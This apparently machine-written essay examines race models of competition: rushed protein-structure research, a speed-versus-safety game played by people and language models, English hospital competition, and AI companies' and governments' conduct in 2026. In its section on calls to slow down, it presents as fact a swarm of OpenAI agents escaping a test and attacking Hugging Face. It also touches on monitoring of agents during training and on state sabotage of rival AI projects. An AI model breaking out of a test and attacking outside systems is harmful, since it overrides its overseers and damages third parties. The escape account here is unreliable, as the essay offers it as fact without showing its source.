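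In their model, two scientists may be working on the same protein in secret. Suppose that the quality of the work after *m* years is 1 − e^(−m), that credit loses value at 10 per cent a year, and that the runner-up gets half as much credit as the winner. The rival is in the race with probability *g*, and may have started up to a year earlier or later. In equilibrium each scientist works until the proportional gain in quality from waiting slightly longer equals the proportional loss:

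1/(e^m − 1) = 0.1 + g/(4 − g)

The 0.1 is the cost of delay, and the last term is the cost of possibly being beaten.

| Chance that a rival is in the race | Time spent | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 years | 91% |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 80% |
| 100% | 1.2 years | 70% |

Scientists also try harder to start projects that promise fame, so *g* is higher for those projects. The model therefore predicts that scientists do their worst work on the problems they consider most important.

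The data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which most journals require biologists to submit their results.

| Quantity | Measure | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Citations predicted from facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein | Explains about 18% of the variation in citations |
| Competition | Whether a second team had already submitted the same protein when the first team's result came out | Misses rivals that a scientist feared but that never got so far |
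| Speed | Time from the X-ray measurements to submission | Leaves out the time spent growing protein crystals |
| Quality | Sharpness of the X-ray data, fit to data held back for checking, and share of implausible bond angles | Covers accuracy only, though the archive calculates or checks the scores itself |

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with proteins at the 10th. The promising ones had about a 10 per cent chance of being in a recorded race, compared with 6 per cent for the others. Teams finished the promising ones two and a half months sooner, on projects that took nearly two years, and the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality also fell when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so the drop does not just reflect careless scientists choosing famous problems. The difference in speed was not statistically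 significant in that comparison, so the evidence for lower quality is stronger than the evidence for rushing.

Structures of promising proteins might be of lower quality because those proteins are harder to solve, rather than because scientists race to solve them. Hill and Stein controlled for the size of each protein, which strongly predicts quality, and this reduced the effect by only about a tenth. A better check uses the structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that aimed to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they had less reason to worry about being first. Quality fell less for the consortia as proteins became more promising, which difficulty alone would not explain.

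The drop in quality from the least to the most promising proteins was 0.4 standard deviations larger in ordinary laboratories than in the consortia. Ordinary laboratories also spent less time on promising proteins than on other proteins, while the consortia spent slightly more. On the least promising proteins, where few rivals were likely, the two groups did work of about the same quality.

This comparison makes the study stronger causal evidence than most research on races, which has no group that faces the same task with less to lose. That inference still depends on hidden difficulty rising with promise equally in both groups. The consortia chose their own targets, which were simpler on average, so they may have avoided the hardest of the promising proteins. Quality also fell by about 0.3 standard deviations among the consortia's structures, which could reflect either difficulty or some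 remaining competition.

In a more direct test, Hill and Stein found that protein structures from recorded races were no worse than others after adjusting for size and year. They think the measure is at fault, because care should depend on whether a scientist fears a race, even if none is recorded. Their survey gives some support for this. Biologists who imagined a project of middling importance put the chance of a rival at 57 per cent, while only about 8 per cent of structures from ordinary laboratories were in a recorded race.

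To get around the problem, Hill and Stein compared human proteins with those of other species, which attract less competition. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a recorded race, and they estimated that this difference lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. Taken literally, going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Either the recorded races capture only a small part of the competition that scientists feel, or human proteins differ in some other way that affects quality.

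The survey also included a randomised experiment, in which Hill and Stein told some biologists that a rival was almost certainly working on a similar project and told others that this was unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17, but the first group's score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 per cent lower. About a tenth of the biologists contacted answered, 309 in all, and they described what they would do, which may be more careful than what they actually do. In a larger version covering ten fields of science, competition lowered the score in ten of 11 groups of researchers.

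### What the rushed work cost

Other teams later solved many of the same proteins again, and these new versions closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality. The best version appeared 4.1 years after the first on average. Improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting over, at a cost of perhaps $120,000. Hill and Stein multiplied the number of repeated structures by the cost of each:

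18,963 × $80,000 ≈ $1.5 billion

54,816 × $160,000 ≈ $8.8 billion

The low figure counts only repeats that fully made up for the lost quality, and the high one counts every repeat. The high figure probably overstates the damage from racing, because scientists also solve a known protein again for other reasons, such as seeing how a drug attaches to it. Neither figure subtracts the benefit of having a rough structure years earlier or adds the harm from delayed research. By one published standard, about 35 per cent of the ordinary laboratories' structures were too blurred for drug design.

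Early structural biologists avoided these races by an informal custom. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left it alone to finish the work. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and biologists became secretive about their projects. Many AI race models predict that restraint is harder with more competitors, and this example fits that prediction, though it is only one case.

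Hill and Stein's evidence supports the claim that fear of losing makes people hurry. It does not show that they would risk a catastrophe for the same reason, because a poor protein structure can be replaced, while the disasters in AI race models are permanent and hurt everyone.

### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave players a choice between speed and safety. Two players, each representing a company, choose Safe or Unsafe in every round. A safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earn more in the round itself:

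| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who is ahead when it ends wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

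In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player can expect to earn:

| Behaviour | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Plays Unsafe once, against a rival who never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, speed and safety conflict little, because two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, both players do much better if both are careful. But a single unsafe move adds little risk and is enough to beat a rival who never makes one, so the temptation to get slightly ahead remains strong even at 90 per cent.

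Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict unsafe play. Both predictions failed. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

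Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent condition later, and players there chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other conditions could be a response to the level of risk, but the three conditions also ran on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans, for example, made up 69 per cent of players in the 10 per cent condition and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent condition. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that covered 338 participants and controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

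### What the exploratory results can show

After both predictions were refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such analysis is exploratory, meaning that researchers choose what to test after seeing the results. It can reveal a real pattern that nobody had thought of, but it also makes false positives more likely. If someone tests ten unrelated patterns and none is real, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. An exploratory finding should therefore be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

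The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy each other. For a player who was level and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had made an unsafe move. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. In the registered regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the odds were 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

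The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the fullest regression, players who were behind were more likely to play Unsafe if both sides had just played Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first move. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were behind were, if anything, less likely to play Unsafe again. A player's position also depends partly on earlier choices, because unsafe moves advance a player and cautious players tend to end up behind.

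An experimenter could separate cause from effect here by pairing people with a computer that makes scripted moves. A condition with no rival would be even more useful, because everyone in this experiment faced a competitor and the results can't show whether competition made anyone less careful. Zizzo's patent-race experiment varied the players' positions but gave them no choice about safety.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model after seeing the data. It contains four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Successful strategies spread through a simulated population. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report what a reconstruction of this model predicts when success strongly affects which strategies spread:

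| Maximum risk | Model's unsafe moves | People's unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had to make a strategy's success almost irrelevant to whether it was copied, and add more random changes of strategy, to bring the model close to the observed averages. Copying could therefore produce those averages, but so could many other rules with that much randomness.

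### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. Running a model is cheaper than paying people, so researchers could test thousands of variations. But a model can return a valid move without having understood the game.

They checked this with 685 test answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model:

| Task | Correct answers |
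|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model got the rules right but usually got the state of the race wrong. Its choices also depended on irrelevant wording. In one test, Pham and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with P and Q and retold the game as different stories. When P meant safe, the story changed the share of unsafe moves by up to 34 percentage points, but when Q meant safe, the story made no difference.

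Pham and colleagues did not report the same audit for the seven other models whose play they compared with people's, so these errors are not evidence that the strongest current models misunderstand the game. Those seven models differed widely in how often they played Unsafe in the first five rounds. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 73 to 83 per cent for the Gemini models, compared with an average of 56 per cent for people.

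GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but for different reasons. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it was nearly useless for predicting GPT-5.4-nano's moves. People also varied much more among themselves than most models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns. Human players showed all 11, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

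A hundred runs of one model are not comparable to a sample of a hundred people. A one-sentence instruction can also change the result. Telling a model to be highly tolerant of risk instead of highly averse to it raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, while people's measured risk attitudes had no visible effect on how they played. Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as replacements for human participants. Model runs can help find unclear instructions before an experiment and show how particular models behave in the game.

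### When competition improves quality

English hospitals provide evidence for and against the claim. In the 1990s they competed for contracts from local health authorities and family doctors, who could negotiate over price. Buyers could see waiting times, but nobody published death rates. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in 2008 that hospitals with more rivals shortened their waiting times while more of their heart attack patients died. This fits the race models' prediction that competitors become faster and less careful.

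From 2006, patients could choose their hospital for planned treatment, and the government fixed the price of each treatment. Hospitals could no longer compete for patients on price, so they had more reason to compete on quality. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found in 2013 that death rates then fell more where hospitals had more rivals, with no increase in costs.

Critics object that an ambulance takes most heart attack patients to the nearest suitable hospital, so patient choice could hardly have saved them. Supporters answer that heart attack deaths are a useful sign of how well a hospital is run overall, because these patients do not choose where to go. That is plausible, but it makes the link between competition and the lives saved indirect.

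The hospitals had rivals in both periods, but they could gain by cutting quality in only one of them. They also did not have to finish first, whereas Hill and Stein expect racing to lower quality only where losers give up a lot and more time reliably produces better work. In most AI race models, precautions only slow a developer down. If customers could recognise a safer system and preferred it, competition would also give developers a reason to take care. But customers have much less reason to pay for protecting people who never use the product, and a catastrophe would harm those people too.

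## What AI laboratories and states have done so far

In September 2026 the leaders of four American AI companies called for their industry to slow down. Race models easily explain these calls, since every player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would like the others to hold back. A better test of these models is what the companies did afterwards and how the American and Chinese governments behaved.

### The calls to slow down

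Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was ahead of its rivals at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. Since about the summer, AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

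The leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI work and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, which is a smaller request than a slowdown.

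Fudenberg and Koh's paper on racing and pacing is dated 24 September, twelve days after Amodei's essay, which it cites in its first sentence. Their model therefore explains the calls only after the fact.

The model doesn't explain very well why AI executives would want everyone to slow down either, if their companies care only about profit. In the model, such companies want a general slowdown only if the yearly hazard is above a limit, which was 2 per cent in the earlier example. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Spread evenly, 10 per cent over ten years is a hazard of about 1.05 per cent a year, which is below that limit. If joint racing raised profits by 20 per cent a year instead of the 4 per cent in the example, the limit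 would be 10 per cent. So executives who sincerely want to slow down must either think the danger is much greater than Hubinger's minimum or care about more than profit.

They may also not be sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the call came from the company winning the race, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Trent writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat". The competing explanations fit the September statements about equally well, but they differ about what should follow:

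| Explanation of the calls | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Each company will hold back if the others do | Companies accept limits that bind all of them and let outsiders check |
| Cheap talk | No company accepts a delay that costs it customers or its place in the race |
| Protection of incumbents | Leading companies support rules that burden newcomers, and drop their support for speed limits if they fall behind |
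| Alarm after the incidents | Support fades if months pass without another incident |

The calls did have a financial cost. AI shares fell that week, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety concerns would delay his company's stock market listing. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November.

Amodei's later proposals also fit the incumbent explanation imperfectly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law with speed limits, which would constrain the leading company most. But they would also tend to preserve the order of the race while Anthropic was in first place. The alarm explanation is harder to separate from the race models, because in those models too, an incident that raises executives' estimate of the hazard should make them more willing to pace.

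### Has any company slowed?

Anthropic has announced the clearest delay. On 30 November it said it had put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to at least January. It had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It will now wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

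These are actions, or at least dated promises, but no one has yet measured a slowdown, and the only measurement so far shows development speeding up. Earlier in November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) describes the pace as twice last year's.

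If Anthropic is moving at twice last year's speed and a six-week delay stops all its progress, it would still move 2 × 46/52, or 1.77, times as fast as last year over the full year. The delay probably slows progress by less than that, since staff can keep improving existing models while they wait to train a new one. METR's finding came before the announcement, so it can't show what effect the delay had, but repeating the measurement in 2027 could.

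Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, it has given up as much as half of that lead. Investors did not seem worried. The company had listed less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. But they had fallen below their issue price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery.

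Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI can improve itself, Claude would go through six more generations before reaching a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of the recommended two to three months would total 12 to 18 months.

In the scenario in Gan's work on prizes, a month of safety research removes about 8 per cent of the remaining hazard. If all three laboratories paused for six weeks at the start and then carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 71. Those inputs are assumptions, and in practice only one laboratory has announced a delay.

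OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Anthropic's best model. This looks like racing, but it would also fit Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which a firm that is behind races until it catches up and only the leader holds back. If OpenAI catches up, its behavior would help distinguish the two explanations, because a pacing company would then slow down and a racing company would not.

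It is also too soon to say how rivals respond when one company slows alone, and the models disagree on this. OpenAI "also wants to pace", according to a heading in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but that is a stated wish rather than evidence of how it behaves.

### The lawsuit against slowing down together

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that they allege the companies' leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

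The suit shows how closely pacing resembles tacit collusion, which economists usually condemn. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back because it expects its rival to respond if it doesn't. Firms that tacitly collude keep prices high for the same reason. American law generally punishes agreements but not similar conduct that each firm chooses for itself. That distinction doesn't appear in the model, where pacing requires only that each firm can watch the other.

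If companies want to slow down and only the law prevents it, they should agree to limit their speed soon after getting an exemption. If they don't, the legal risk was probably an excuse.

### An accord without a speed limit

President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties.

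On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It is too early to check compliance with either deadline.

Gan's model implies that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as before. Audits could still make development safer. In his scenario, forcing every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. If the laboratories coordinated their speed, the chance would be about 4 per cent. Gan's paper, like Fudenberg and Koh's, came after the event it analyses, but his claim that the race will not slow is still a forecast, because most of the period it covers lies ahead.

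Domestic politics explains the accord without a race model. A voluntary accord lets the administration show concern about AI without passing a law, and it gives the companies an argument against stricter rules. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding. If the companies accept that, the accord was more than a way to avoid regulation. The audits would get a good test if an auditor objected shortly before a release. A company that then waited while a rival launched would be giving up a real advantage for safety.

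### Safety work when a rival is close

The race models' most worrying prediction is that companies become less careful when they are behind or nearly level. Several episodes since 2023 bear on it:

| Date | Company and position | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Google, behind OpenAI | Released the chatbot Bard despite internal warnings, employees told Bloomberg |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, roughly level with rivals | Gave some testers days instead of months, the Financial Times reported |
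| April 2025 | OpenAI, roughly level | Adopted a policy that lets it adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, behind Chinese laboratories in downloadable models | Delayed its own downloadable model for more safety tests |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, near the front | Dropped a promise not to train models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures beforehand, TIME reported |
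| November 2026 | Anthropic, ahead | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

Four of the six episodes fit the prediction, and Anthropic's delay is compatible with it, since a secure leader can be careful without losing its lead. OpenAI's delay in July 2025 goes against it. Six episodes are far too few for a statistical test, and they are not a random sample. Rushed testing may be overrepresented, because only testers who have too little time have a reason to complain to a newspaper.

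The two policy changes are stronger evidence for the models than the rushed releases because the companies attributed them to competition, which is also the models' explanation. OpenAI's policy explicitly mentions a rival's conduct. Anthropic's leaders told TIME that stopping alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead, and the company's new policy promises a delay only if its leaders think it is ahead and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic's conduct in November is consistent with that condition. Its conduct after losing the lead would show whether the condition determines its decisions.

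But people in these companies have been reading about AI races for years. Amodei writes of a "race to the bottom" and says Anthropic was founded to encourage a race to the top. As with Schelling and the Cold War, they may have learned from the theory how to describe their decisions.

Testing can also get shorter for reasons other than competition. OpenAI said in 2025 that automation had made its tests more efficient, and a small update to an existing model needs less checking than a new model. Outside pressure can also make labs more careful. When METR began reviewing OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents in the summer of 2026, the company wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, but it now does so for its most capable models.

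To tell whether competition or automation better explains shorter testing, researchers would need to know how many days outside testers had with each model, how much the model differed from the previous one, and how close the nearest rival was to a release. Competition is the more likely cause if testing shrinks mainly when a rival is close to a release, while automation is more likely if testing shrinks steadily whatever rivals do.

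### Chips and open models

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips abroad. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

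A state in a race for a decisive prize should want to slow its rival, and export controls on chips do that without an attack. But American policy has been less consistent than this motive would suggest. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. A government convinced that the race would decide its future would be unlikely to make that deal. Nvidia's interests and the wider trade dispute with China explain it better. The race explanation would gain support if Washington tightened controls when China caught up, but commerce and domestic politics would be the better explanation if controls followed the trade talks regardless of the gap.

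In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposes a third use for restrictions, as a threat to secure a mutual deal. He argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress. In the repeated game, this threat lowers China's payoff from racing, but it works only if China believes that Washington would relax the pressure after a deal. Amodei wants both coordination with China and firm export controls, which together give China less reason to agree.

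Chinese laboratories have kept competing, whereas followers in the most extreme research-race model give up. The laboratories have competed partly by publishing AI models that anyone can download and run. In November 2026, The Record described a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which found that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

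In Gan's formal model, full and immediate publication slows every laboratory. China's open models are far from that, because a finished AI model reveals only part of how its makers built it, and the American leaders keep theirs closed. Katz and Shapiro's work on standards offers a simpler explanation for China's openness, that firms with small networks favour openness because it helps them win users. If that is right, a Chinese company should become more secretive as it gets stronger. Alibaba did keep Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, closed in September 2025. But if a Chinese laboratory took the overall lead and still published its best model, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

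### Can the two governments hold each other back?

On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" in a speech quoted by the Center for American Progress. A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma could reason this way, and so could a player in a Stag Hunt who distrusts the other side. We can't tell from the remark which game better describes Bessent's position. In a Stag Hunt, he would pause if he were confident that China would.

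His argument also depends on how close China is. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who think pacing would let China win misjudge Beijing's capabilities. The comparison is a fair warning because the missile forecasts of the late 1950s were inflated, though later American intelligence estimates were too low. If analysts published dated forecasts of Chinese AI, a later scholar could check them as Wohlstetter checked the missile estimates.

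The US and Chinese governments have talked little about AI. China Books Review's *Before parity* reports one official dialogue devoted to AI under President Biden, in Switzerland. His administration also obtained a joint commitment that only humans would control nuclear weapons. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda before President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. The White House then announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

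A hotline does not restrict AI development or require inspections. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that states would reach agreements of this kind first, because they reveal no secrets. But governments that only wanted to look responsible would also choose them. An easy agreement can still come before one that restricts what states do. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the ban on atmospheric tests. A verifiable limit on training or computing power would be hard to explain as only an attempt to look responsible.

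In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Connor Martin, a fellow there, concludes that the industry's incentives make a slowdown unlikely. He sees the companies in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

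Martin and Kelly could be right that both sides would do better with restraint even if the Council is right that neither will start. They differ on whether each side can check the other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that rules can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit, but the companies in the Council's account have no such assurance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

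The sooner the race might end, the faster checks must detect cheating. With the payoffs used earlier for arms control and a discount factor of 0.9, an agreement survived if checks detected cheating within about six and a half years. If a government instead sees a three-in-four chance that the race will be over within a year, the discount factor is 0.25. Checks must then detect cheating within six months, since 0.25^0.5 is 0.5, so annual audits would be too slow.

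The two analyses also concern different actors. A company answers to investors, but a government can order all its companies to slow down at once, so market pressure need not prevent a treaty, though it can make one unpopular. The Council cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP next year, which gives a president an economic reason to keep the race going. If verification became cheap and reliable and the two governments still refused limits, the Council's emphasis on incentives would look right. If they accepted limits soon afterwards, Martin and Kelly's analysis would look right.

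China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues for reaching an agreement now, while only about two dozen laboratories in the two countries work at the frontier. Most race models also imply that restraint gets harder as the number of competitors grows.

### Sabotage

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's prediction that states will sabotage a rival's AI project. Root's formal model has a similar result when the game is played once: mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

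In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that commercial data centres can be military targets, but they are a weak test of the prediction because they were part of a wider war and can be explained without a theory of superintelligence.

An absence of reported interference between the United States and China would also be weak evidence. A victim might mistake covert interference for a technical fault or ordinary hacking, or might prefer to keep it secret. And if no state is close to a decisive AI, the prediction doesn't apply yet. An explicit warning would be more informative, such as China naming a level of AI capability that it would use force to prevent.

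Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if adversaries see American AI as a severe enough threat, the risk of extreme preventive action against the United States may rise, even if the AI could never do what they fear. They propose that Washington show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. The risk of preventive action gives the leader a reason for restraint that most race models leave out, because the follower in those models can only race or pause.
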